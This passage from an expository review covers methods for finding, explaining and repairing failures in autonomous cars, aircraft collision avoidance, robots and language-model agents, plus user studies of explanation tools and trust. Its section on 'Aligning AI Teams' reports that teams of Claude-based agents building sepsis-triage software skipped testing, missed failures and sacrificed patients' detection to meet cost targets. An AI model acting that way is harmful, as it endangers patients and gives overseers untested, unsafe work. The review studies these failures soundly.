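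More than half of the collected failures are still unavoidable. To exclude them, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a safe distance based on road users' speeds, reaction times and braking power, and prescribe how each must respond once the distance is too short. The search then counts a crash only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In a test with one pedestrian, the ordinary search mostly found crashes in which the car had behaved properly. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded crash, and in most of them for over a quarter of the time steps. In one crash, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

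Under the rules this filter uses, the car can be at fault only once the situation is already dangerous. A car that was going too fast for the distance it could see, but then braked as hard as the rules require, would probably not count as at fault. An engineer who discards that crash loses evidence about the speed she chose for the car.

### Describing a failure mode in logic

Twenty-five recordings are still a lot to compare by eye. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some point", and each can carry a time interval. Corso and Kochenderfer used it to describe the disturbances that make a simulated car crash while it turns left across the path of an oncoming car. Their search found this formula:

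□[0, 0.36] a_major

The formula is "at every moment in the first 0.36 seconds, the other car accelerates hard." Of the runs that fit it, 96.8% ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% when the simulator picked the other driver's possible actions with equal probability. The formula also makes the weakness fairly clear. The car under test judges the gap from the other car's initial speed and starts its turn, but the other car speeds up and just reaches it as it finishes turning.

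To find such formulas, Corso and Kochenderfer start with 1,000 random ones and simulate runs that fit each. A formula scores well if its runs crash and the disturbances in them are probable. The algorithm keeps good formulas, alters or combines them, and repeats this for 30 generations.

The search found a different weakness when the oncoming car started at a higher speed. The other driver switches on a turn signal but drives straight ahead, and the car under test pulls out. This happened in 99.4% of the runs that fit the formula.

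Some formulas are less useful. From a third starting position, only 16.4% of the runs that fit the formula crashed. That is about 90 times the comparison rate, but the formula describes a risky situation without identifying what turns it into a crash. In a pedestrian-crossing test, the formula fixed the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other. Every run that fit it ended in a collision, but such specific values are closer to a description of one crash than of a failure mode.

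### Sorting near mid-air collisions

A single formula describes one failure mode, but an engineer with thousands of recordings may not know how many failure modes they contain. The developers of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, had this problem with their simulated near mid-air collisions. The industry body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to the existing system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues reported that ACAS X cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% in large sets of simulated encounters. The remaining failures are rare, and each recording mixes numbers, such as airspeed, with yes/no signals, such as whether the system is giving an instruction.

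In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) sort such recordings with a *grammar-based decision tree*. Each question in the tree is a formula in temporal logic, and a grammar defines which formulas are allowed, whereas an ordinary decision tree splits the data with questions about single numbers, such as whether a speed is below 200. In their illustration, the first question is whether "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". If the answer is no, the next question is whether at some point an advisory is active while the vertical rate is below 2. Each recording ends up in exactly one group, and the answers leading to that group form its description. A program translates the formulas into English by replacing each symbol with a phrase.

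At each branch, the algorithm picks the formula with the lowest score:

f = w₁ I + w₂ N

I measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, N measures the length of the formula, and the weights set the balance between them. For two possible outcomes, each group adds 2p(1 − p) to I, where p is the share of its recordings with one of the outcomes. Suppose a long formula (N = 12) separates collisions from safe flights perfectly, so I = 0. A short one (N = 4) leaves each group 90% pure, so I = 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.05, the long formula scores 0.60 and the short one 0.56. The algorithm picks the short one because its score is lower, even though it misplaces a few recordings. The score doesn't measure whether engineers understand the formula.

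A tree finds what distinguishes the failures from other runs, which may not be what caused them. If the collisions cluster where pilots did not respond, the engineer still has to re-run some of them with a pilot who does respond before changing how the system alerts the crew.

Researchers usually group language-model agents' failures by the kind of mistake. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 486 failed runs. In customer-service tasks, 52.4% of the decisive errors contradicted the task instructions and 46.3% contradicted something from earlier in the run. In coding tasks, 73.4% contradicted the instructions. A developer might respond to the coding result by repeating the instructions during a long run. However, the labels are less reliable than such precise percentages make them seem. On the customer-service runs, pairs of annotators agreed on the decisive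 step 91.2% of the time but on the type of error only 68.9% of the time, even though all of them had seen suggestions from the same three language models.

### Choosing the failure mode to fix

An engineer with limited time needs to know which failure mode does the most harm, and the left-turn formulas allow a rough comparison. In Corso and Kochenderfer's model of the other driver, hard acceleration has a probability of 0.001 at each time step. The formula requires it at two steps in a row, which happens in about one in a million turns. The misleading signal requires only one unusual action, with a probability of 0.001. Nearly all runs that match either formula end in a crash, so the misleading signal would cause about a thousand times as many crashes. The two results come from different starting positions, and the researchers chose the probabilities themselves, so the engineer should check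 them against real traffic. But the difference is large enough that the misleading signal would still cause more crashes even if the model had quite large errors.

The car in this test follows written rules, so engineers can repair it by editing those rules, which a learned policy doesn't have. For example, they could make the car wait until a signalling car has actually slowed down.

### Practising the critical moments

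An engineer can instead give a learned policy extra practice at the moments that decide a run's outcome. StateMask (2023) tried this by resetting the simulator to the states its method marked as important and continuing training from there. The policy could overfit to those states and do worse elsewhere.

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues addressed this with RICE. Each practice run starts from an important state with probability p and from the usual starting point otherwise. Values of 0.25 and 0.5 worked best. RICE also pays the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so that it tries something other than its old habit:

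R′ = R + λ ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²

R is the normal reward, s′ is the new state, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The network f has fixed random weights, and f̂ is trained to match its output on the states the agent visits. f̂ matches f poorly in states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is large there and shrinks as the agent visits them more.

Cheng and colleagues compared RICE with three alternatives: more of the ordinary training, practice from important states only, and jump-start training, in which the old policy plays the first part of a run and a new one takes over. They also ran RICE with randomly chosen states in place of the important ones. These are the average rewards on two of their eight tasks, where higher is better:

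| Retraining | Simulated driving | Network defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.30 | −23.64 |
| More ordinary training | 13.37 | −23.58 |
| Jump-start training | 11.26 | −22.97 |
| Important states only | 7.62 | −26.98 |
| RICE, random states | 11.72 | −25.94 |
| RICE, important states | 17.03 | −20.02 |

Retraining only on the important states made both policies worse than no retraining. Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence that the explanation itself helped, since nothing else differs. In driving, random states gave a gain of 1.4 and important states a gain of 6.7. On some tasks the choice hardly mattered. A simulated hopping robot's score improved from 3,559 to 3,664 with important states and to 3,649 with random ones.

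A higher total reward doesn't prove that any particular failure has gone away, because the policy may have improved somewhere else. RICE also gives the agent more practice in important states, but a state can be important without the agent's action there being to blame for the failure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may already take the best action in such a state, in which case more practice there is mostly wasted.

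### Adding explained failures to the training data

Some robots plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that such models often predict success for actions that fail. Even after further training on the official data, one model rated about 80% of 484 failed runs of simulated tabletop tasks as likely successes. The paper suggests that the training data may be the cause. If the data contains only one action for each situation, a model can fit it perfectly without learning that a different action would have led to a different result.

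Their repair, CureWM, creates the missing comparisons:

1. Take a recording in which the robot succeeds, and keep its actions unchanged up to a chosen moment.
2. Alter the actions after that moment, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, at several strengths.
3. Carry out each altered version, in simulation or on a real robot, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Train the model further on the failures and the successes, together with ordinary data.

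The cause of each failure in this collection is known, because the altered actions are the only deliberate difference from a run that worked. After training, the share of failures that the model rated as successes fell to 30.2%, and the average over four separately trained models was 37.9%. On a real robot arm, the model made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failing action sequences, down from 27.

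To test whether the comparisons mattered, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 altered failures and another on 140 new failures that a robot had produced by itself. Both models were trained on the same successful runs and for the same length of time. The model trained on altered failures rated successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones, compared with 0.014 for the other model. This is a large advantage for the same amount of failure data, but the two sets also differed in the kind and timing of the failures, so the shared beginnings may not explain all of it.

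A model can also appear fixed because it now rates all actions lower. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled all the altered runs as failures, including 580 that had succeeded, the model's average rating for successful actions dropped to 0.147, compared with 0.582 under correct labels. Even the model trained on correct labels raised false alarms on 38.0% of successful runs, up from 31.0% before.

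### Telling the agent about its mistake

A developer who can't retrain a language model can still change its instructions. Qi and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis is useful for making those changes. Their system, TRAJDEBUG, lists the errors in a failed run, quotes evidence for each, groups repeated errors, and checks whether the agent later repaired them. A language model then usually picks the decisive error from those that still affected the outcome. Most errors turn out not to matter. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators found 331 errors besides the decisive ones, and the agents had repaired 205 of them.

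In one run, a customer of a simulated airline wanted a business-class upgrade for at most $200. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin on every flight in a booking. The system tried to charge for both flights, and the payment failed. The agent then tried one payment method after another until it handed the customer to a human. TRAJDEBUG identified step 25 as the root cause, as the annotators had. Someone who read only the end of the log would advise the agent about payments instead.

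For the repair test, Qi and colleagues turned each diagnosis into advice, added it to the agent's instructions and reran the failed task. In one comparison, only the step identified as the mistake differed. It came either from TRAJDEBUG or from a plain prompt asking a model to find the mistake, and the same program then wrote the advice in the same form.

| Tasks solved | Airline | Retail | Coding |
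|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 78.0% | 84.2% | 72.0% |
| Retry, step from plain prompt | 86.0% | 90.4% | 78.0% |
| Retry, step from TRAJDEBUG | 88.0% | 93.0% | 80.0% |

Locating the step more accurately adds two to three percentage points, or, judging by the percentages, one airline task, three retail tasks and two coding tasks. Most of the improvement also occurred with the plain prompt. Some of it may come from the second attempt alone, since no condition repeated the failed tasks without advice. The scores also couldn't fall, because the agent retried only the tasks it had failed.

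In a second experiment, which is closer to a design change, Qi and colleagues collected advice from the failures in one third of the tasks and gave all of it to the agent for the other two thirds. Success rose from 78.8% to 84.8% on the airline tasks, from 84.2% to 90.8% on the retail tasks and from 71.6% to 76.1% on the coding tasks. In total, the agent solved about ten more of the 176 tasks. Advice based on the plain prompt lowered the airline score by three points and left the coding score unchanged, so a poor diagnosis can do harm when a developer applies it to every task. TRAJDEBUG's better diagnoses take about 1.4 million tokens per failed run, 40 times as many as the plain prompt.

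### Changing who is responsible

When several agents work together, the fault may lie in how the work is divided. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Meeting both requirements was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software would have to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

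The teams sacrificed more patients to save money than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer had one module to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. To estimate how much these behaviours mattered, the researchers calculated each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team and then recalculated it for runs in which the agents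 tested, noticed and fixed to the same extent. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, taking all five models together:

| Arrangement | Advantage over ordinary team | Advantage at equal testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

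The safety lead is one programmer who is responsible for the safety of the whole system and may change anyone's code. Most of the lead's advantage disappears in the right-hand column, as expected if the lead works by restoring the missing checks. The safety document, which the manager writes before dividing up the work, hardly changes the checks. It still improves the result, apparently by making each programmer more cautious, without addressing the diagnosed cause.

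The figures are somewhat doubtful because the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew how each run had ended. Naming a lead provides better evidence because it changes the suspected cause directly, and both the behaviour and the results improved when this was done. Several natural remedies, including reviews of each module, did not close the gap. An instruction that made every programmer personally responsible for safety did not close it either, apparently because each agent could still leave the duty to another.

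In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, using the lead and the document together worked most reliably, but with Opus 4.6 the team still remained eight points behind the single agent. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model in this task, so diffusion of responsibility is a weaker explanation here than in the sepsis task. All the agents were Claude models.

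### Testing the fix on new cases

A repaired system may pass a test on the recorded failure even though the cause remains. In the roundabout example, the new braking threshold gets the car moving, but the network still mistakes the red truck for a possible red light.

The repair may also create a new failure. Xu and colleagues trained one robot model on altered recordings of grasping tasks. The model became slightly better at telling failed runs from successful ones, but the robot got worse at its tasks, which a test of the predictions alone would have missed. It opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before the repair and 17 of 30 afterwards. Its success at closing double doors fell from 30 of 30 to 23 of 30. Longer training recovered most of the loss, bringing the results to 26 and 29.

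After a change, an engineer should therefore run at least these tests:

- the recorded failure
- new cases that fit the description of the failure mode
- ordinary cases that the old version handled well
- a fresh search for failures of the new version

Engineers can use the logical formulas to generate the new cases. Before a repair, 96.8% of the left turns that fit the acceleration formula ended in a crash. If the repaired car completes 100 such turns without a crash, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true crash rate on these turns is below about 3%, because zero failures in n independent runs puts the upper limit near 3/n. But in all 100 turns, the other car accelerates in the first 0.36 seconds. If the new rule covers only that case, the car may still pull out in front of a driver who accelerates half a second later, which the fresh search is meant to catch.

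Repeating the search for failures after every change takes a lot of simulation. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, proposes reusing what was learned from searching the previous version, so that finding failures in the next one takes fewer runs. Some failures are too rare for this kind of testing to show whether a change fixed them. If a car makes a mistake once in 10,000 encounters, the engineer needs about 30,000 encounters without the mistake to show that the rate has fallen, and simulated encounters may lack whatever causes the mistake on the road.

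### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around such a bus. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

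The update did not eliminate the failure mode. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into the vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The update may still have made violations rarer. NHTSA's total count of violations is not public, and it would not be enough to tell, because the periods before and after the update differ in length and probably in how often the cars met school buses. An analyst would also need the number of encounters in each period. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which might mean that a later change worked. But a car can break the rule without getting a ticket, and schools close for the summer. NHTSA's recall query is not a finding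 of fault. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Reuters reports that the original defect could make a car pass a bus after slowing down or stopping. This suggests that the software often responded to the bus, and that the error lay in the decision to drive on. If the later incidents follow the same pattern, the update probably left part of the original cause in place. If the cars no longer slow down at all, the cause is probably different, and the update may have introduced it.

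## Do explanations help engineers find faults?

Replaying a failed run can show that an explanation is correct, but not that it saves an engineer any work. To test whether it does, researchers give people a faulty program or a failed run, let some of them use an explanation, and compare what they find and how long they take. The experiments are small, often with a dozen participants or fewer.

### Ranked lines of code

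Tools that compare failing and passing tests can rank the lines of an ordinary program by how suspicious they are. Researchers usually judged these tools by how near the top of the list the faulty line appeared. This assumes that a programmer reads down the list and recognises the fault when she reaches it.

Parnin and Orso tested this assumption in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). In their main experiment, 24 graduate students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. In one, a square block in a version of Tetris jumped upwards when the player rotated it. In the other, NanoXML, a library for reading XML files, wrongly reported that two tags didn't match. Each student had a ranked list for one bug and only an ordinary debugger for the other.

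Students took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, which was harder, they took 20:16 with the list and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both bugs, the average Tetris time was 8:51 with the list and 14:28 without it, a significant difference. This evidence is weaker because Parnin and Orso chose the ten by their performance in the same experiment. But an earlier trial with 34 students also found a significant gain on Tetris.

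Changing the faulty line's rank had no significant effect. Parnin and Orso gave the list to ten more students, but for one group they moved the faulty Tetris line down from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line up from 83rd to 16th. The group with the better NanoXML list was a little slower. Ten people are too few to rule out an effect, but it might be small because students jumped around in the list, looking for lines that fitted their own guess about the cause. Of ten students known to have clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped there. The others went on using the tool for another ten minutes on average, because they couldn't tell from the line what was wrong with it.

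The list may still have led to better repairs. The Tetris fault was a wrong value for the number of ways the square could be turned. Quite a few students without the list changed the rotation code to get around the problem instead of correcting the value, while no one with the list did. The workaround stops the failure but leaves the fault in place, like raising the braking threshold in the roundabout.

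Parnin and Orso also describe a more successful tool, Whyline. A programmer clicks on something on the screen and asks, for example, why a rectangle is blue, and the tool shows the code responsible. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with a traditional debugger. The two studies used different programs and different people, so we can't tell from them which feature made the difference. But Whyline answers a question the programmer has already asked, whereas the students had to work out why a line was on the list.

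### Faults in learned models and policies

A learned model has no faulty line of code, so researchers plant a fault and test whether an explanation reveals it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) sorts these faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model itself, or the test inputs. An explanation method may reveal one kind of fault and miss another. People can also spot a fault from the predictions alone, so a fair experiment needs a group that sees only the predictions. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes one design with such a group.

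*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which crowd workers looked for a fault caused by missing values in the data. The explanations were shown in plots that combined 1,000 data points. Workers consistently did better with explanations from SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, or from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, than with predictions alone. Those given LIME, which approximates a model near one prediction, did not do as well. Explanations can therefore help even non-specialists if the method suits the fault and the display makes the pattern visible. However, the workers were looking for a particular kind of fault, which is easier than finding out why a system failed when the cause could be anything.

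Policies are harder to judge because they may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could predict what an agent would do in an unfamiliar part of a small four-room grid world. Every participant watched ten videos of the agent. Some saw random runs from the usual starting room, and others saw runs that contained the moments when the policy was most certain of its action. The rest saw counterfactual trajectories, in which a separate program steered the agent to an unusual position before the agent continued by itself.

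In one test, participants chose which of three videos showed the agent's behaviour in a new room. In the other, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

| Videos shown | Picked the right behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with critical moments | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |

Frost and colleagues report a significant improvement on the first test and no improvement on the second. But guessing would give 33% on the first test, so the people who saw counterfactual trajectories did about as well as chance. The other groups did far worse than chance. They had seen the agent start only in a room where it usually succeeds, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeds, so they probably picked that video.

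The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on ordinary recordings than for a new kind of explanation. The counterfactual trajectories in this experiment show more varied behaviour but do not explain why the agent acted as it did. To find out whether a written explanation adds anything, an engineer should compare it with runs from more varied starting points, since those runs alone may correct a false impression.

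The user study behind *ACTER*'s negative result on counterfactual action sequences tested 60 non-experts recruited online, who each studied ten training examples.

### Reading the record of an agent's run

Recent studies of language-model agents are closer to an engineer's real work. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave 12 computer-science students and doctoral candidates recordings of three programming agents. Half read the agents' original logs. The other half used a debugger that presents the run as a conversation, summarises each message in one sentence and shows how the code changed along the way.

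Participants had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the software around the language model. Those with logs found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, and those with the debugger in 6 of 10. In one run, an agent received a message that its edit to a file had succeeded, but a bug had kept the change from reaching the file. Someone who trusted the log would look elsewhere for the problem, while the debugger made it easy to see that the code hadn't changed. When participants answered 14 questions about what an agent had done, the debugger barely helped (67% correct, compared with 64% with logs).

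Hutter and Pradel report a significant difference for each bug, but the numbers don't seem to support that. For each bug, three of five people succeeded with the debugger and one of six without it. A gap at least that large in the debugger's favour would arise by chance about one time in five. The two bugs together are stronger evidence, though still from only 11 people. The participants worked from recorded runs, so the benefit probably came from the display rather than the debugger's ability to pause and edit a live agent.

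Other researchers have mostly tested how well people read a run. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 users of coding agents ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real runs, half of them shown in the agent's ordinary log and half as a branching diagram. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) had eight people look up facts about long research runs in two viewers. In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers spent 20 minutes on one failed run using a log and 20 minutes on another using a summary organised into plans, actions and single operations.

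| Study | What it measured | Ordinary log or viewer | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel | Bugs found | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Yan and colleagues | Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Yan and colleagues | Time per question | 100 s | 44 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | Correct answers | 80% | 93% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time per question | 145 s | 90 s |
| *DiLLS* | Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |

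The new tool did better every time, but most of these measures only loosely reflect how well people can find an unknown fault. People with an ordinary log scored 76% in one study but found the bug in only 17% of attempts in another, possibly because the first used multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer. In Zhao and colleagues' study, only two or three of the 14 or 15 questions about each run concerned debugging. The time savings were significant only for questions about how long the agent had spent on something and which files it had produced.

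The *DiLLS* result is hard to interpret because nobody knew the correct list of failures, so a longer list may just contain more mistakes. Participants agreed with each other more often when they used the tool. Three people examined each run in each condition, and all three named 58% of the reported failures with the tool, compared with 20% with the log. They may have agreed because they were right, but the summary includes the agents' own judgements of whether they were making progress, and a wrong judgement could have misled all three people in the same way. Average confidence was also higher with the tool, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4 with the log, so any mistakes among the extra failures would matter a good deal.

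### Giving people a diagnosis

An automatic diagnosis states a cause for the failure, which a viewer leaves the engineer to work out. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a failed run to ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs. Participants saw the raw record, the record with an explanation from a general chatbot, or a structured report with a diagram, a stated cause and suggested repairs. The developers identified the root cause 42% of the time with the raw record, 68% with the chatbot's explanation and 89% with the report. For the non-technical participants, the figures were 18%, 52% and 76%.

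The chatbot is a useful comparison because any engineer can ask one. By these figures, it accounted for more than half of the developers' improvement. However, there are two reasons to treat the study with caution. Of the 32 failures collected, 18 were runs in which the agent reached its limit on attempts, which Joshi had set as low as one in some runs. When a report names that limit as the cause, the task is mostly reading. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for planning failures, counting one among the 32 in one place and putting their share at 43.8% in another.

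*XAgen* (2025) also includes a language model that judges each agent's output and explains its verdict. Eight people preferred the tool to a combination of raw logs and a commercial viewer, and some said the judge pointed them to the agent at fault. The study recorded only their opinions, so it can't show whether they found more faults. Some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions, which saves time but also adds any mistakes the judge made to the repair.

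### Testing a guess

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets an engineer test a diagnosis by rewinding a team of agents to an earlier message, editing that message and rerunning the agents from there. Six people from Microsoft each studied two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that only displayed the messages. They described the errors equally well with either version, although five of the six preferred the full tool.

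Eight other people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. Two succeeded. The study had no comparison group, and failed agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help, so it isn't clear how much the editing contributed. The participants rated the ability to rewind and edit 4.9 out of 5 and said it helped them understand the agents. That is plausible, since they could see what a changed message led to, but nobody measured their understanding.

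Engineers can also test an explanation by comparing several runs of the same task. In a case study from *InconLens* (2026), an expert compared five runs in which agents had to rebalance an investment portfolio. None finished. In some runs, the agents got stuck searching websites for prices, while in others they got further by writing a program to fetch them. The logs showed that websites had blocked the browsing agent with a check that visitors were human. If the expert had seen only one stuck run, they might have concluded that the agent was bad at searching. Five other experts tried the paper's tool and liked it, but the evaluation had no comparison condition, so it doesn't show whether they would have done as well with the five logs side by side.

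### Short tasks, novices and weak methods

A short time limit can make an explanation tool look worse or better than it is. AGDebugger's participants spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they made their first edit, so its disappointing results may be due to the short session. In another experiment, people who failed to find a bug in a log within 12 minutes might have found it in an hour, and the tool's advantage would then be the time it saved. That could still be very valuable to a company with many failures to investigate.

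Participants' inexperience could reasonably explain some of the results with learned policies. Frost and colleagues noticed that some crowd workers assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere, and an engineer who builds such agents would be less likely to assume this. However, their experiment was also unusually easy in other ways, because the world was tiny and the researchers wrote the exploration program by hand to reach every part of it. Inexperience is also a weaker explanation for the AGDebugger results, since the participants all had experience with language models and still described the errors no better with the full tool. With only six people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

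The methods have improved since 2011, when the ranked list put the NanoXML fault in 83rd place. But better accuracy would not have solved the students' main difficulty, because most of those who reached the faulty line didn't recognise the fault. Current tools can address that difficulty by giving a reason along with a location. The reason may be wrong, though, since even the best method in DeFA's comparison named the right step in only about half of the runs on a standard benchmark. Joshi's classifier put 26 of 32 failures in the right category, but the published scores don't separate the participants who received a correct diagnosis from those who received a wrong one.

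So far, the case is strongest for tools that show engineers something hard to see in the ordinary record, such as an edit that never reached the file. Similarly, two Volvo engineers rated the timelines of mining-truck incidents more favourably than the diagnoses. An engineer can check a timeline or a file change against the original record, but checking a diagnosis may take her as long as finding the cause herself.

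## Do explanations raise trust, and is that trust justified?

A passenger is usually less able than an engineer to check an explanation. She has no recording to compare it with and may have only seconds to decide whether to take the wheel. An explanation that makes her feel safer helps her only if the car is safe in that situation.

Many experiments on this question use software that advises a person on a decision, such as a medical diagnosis. The user can accept or reject the advice, much as the driver of an automated car can let it drive or take over.

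### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

The most common definition of trust in this research comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) summarises it as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. *Reliance* is what the person then does, such as accepting a diagnosis or letting the car steer. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance, since a person who trusts a system may still do the job herself, and people sometimes rely on systems they distrust because they have no alternative.

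The behavioural counterpart of justified trust is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. They warn that questionnaires can't replace such measurements, since a person may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with her.

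Agreement causes trouble for the behavioural measures too. If a user reaches a wrong answer by herself and the system then gives the same answer, the older measures count her as relying too much, although the advice changed nothing. Newer measures therefore have the user answer first and look only at cases where the system disagrees with her:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers she corrects ÷ wrong first answers that meet right advice

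relative self-reliance = right first answers she keeps ÷ right first answers that meet wrong advice

A perfect user would score 1 on both measures. Suppose a user answers ten questions wrong, then gets right advice on each and corrects four of her answers. She answers another five questions right, then gets wrong advice on each and keeps four of her answers. She scores 0.4 for taking good advice and 0.8 for resisting bad advice.

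Participants answered first in 20 of the 22 experiments. This makes the measurement cleaner but the task less like driving, since a driver doesn't choose a manoeuvre before the car makes one. Having to answer first may also make people think harder.

### An adviser who is right 80 times in 100

More trust and better results don't prove that people are judging advice well. Suppose, for example, that an adviser answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Users can follow each answer or choose the opposite, so rejecting a wrong answer gives them the right one.

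| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 20 points | 5 points |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 8 = 72 | 76 + 2 = 78 |

With explanations, users follow 94 answers instead of 76 and make six more correct decisions. A company could truthfully report that its explanations increased both reliance and accuracy, even though users have become much worse at telling right advice from wrong. The explanations made them more willing to agree with everything, which raises their accuracy because the adviser is usually right. They would do even better, with 80 correct decisions, if they always agreed.

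Suppose the adviser becomes less accurate but users still follow its right answers as often as before, and its wrong answers too. The benefit of explanations then disappears when the adviser is right two thirds of the time, and below that explanations reduce the number of correct decisions. If the adviser is right 50 times in 100, users make 60 correct decisions without explanations and an average of 52.5 with them. A developer who tests explanations on easy cases could therefore conclude that they help, even if they do harm on hard cases.

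One kind of mistake may also be more harmful than the other. In the original example, the explanations prevent 12 mistaken rejections and cause six mistaken acceptances. If accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good. For the driver of an automated car, an unnecessary takeover is usually a nuisance, while failing to take over when needed can cause a crash.

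### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Explainability and trust in AI are weakly correlated. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The paper calls the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the paper's own scale, where moderate correlations start at 0.3.

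The studies' results also vary widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than sampling error. Based on the published estimate of those differences, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. The narrow confidence interval describes only the average, so a designer can learn little from it about how her own users will react.

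The spread may be partly because people also base their trust on things other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculation but trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a company, had made it.

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. A correlation with reported trust can't show whether people followed the system when they should have, or whether the system deserved their trust. A persuasive explanation of a faulty system would strengthen the correlation as much as an accurate explanation of a good one. An explanation that exposed a fault and put users off would weaken it, even though the explanation had worked as intended. Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, similarly argue that models people can inspect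 may well create distrust, and that these models are valuable because they let users decide whether to trust them.

### Eggs and pancakes

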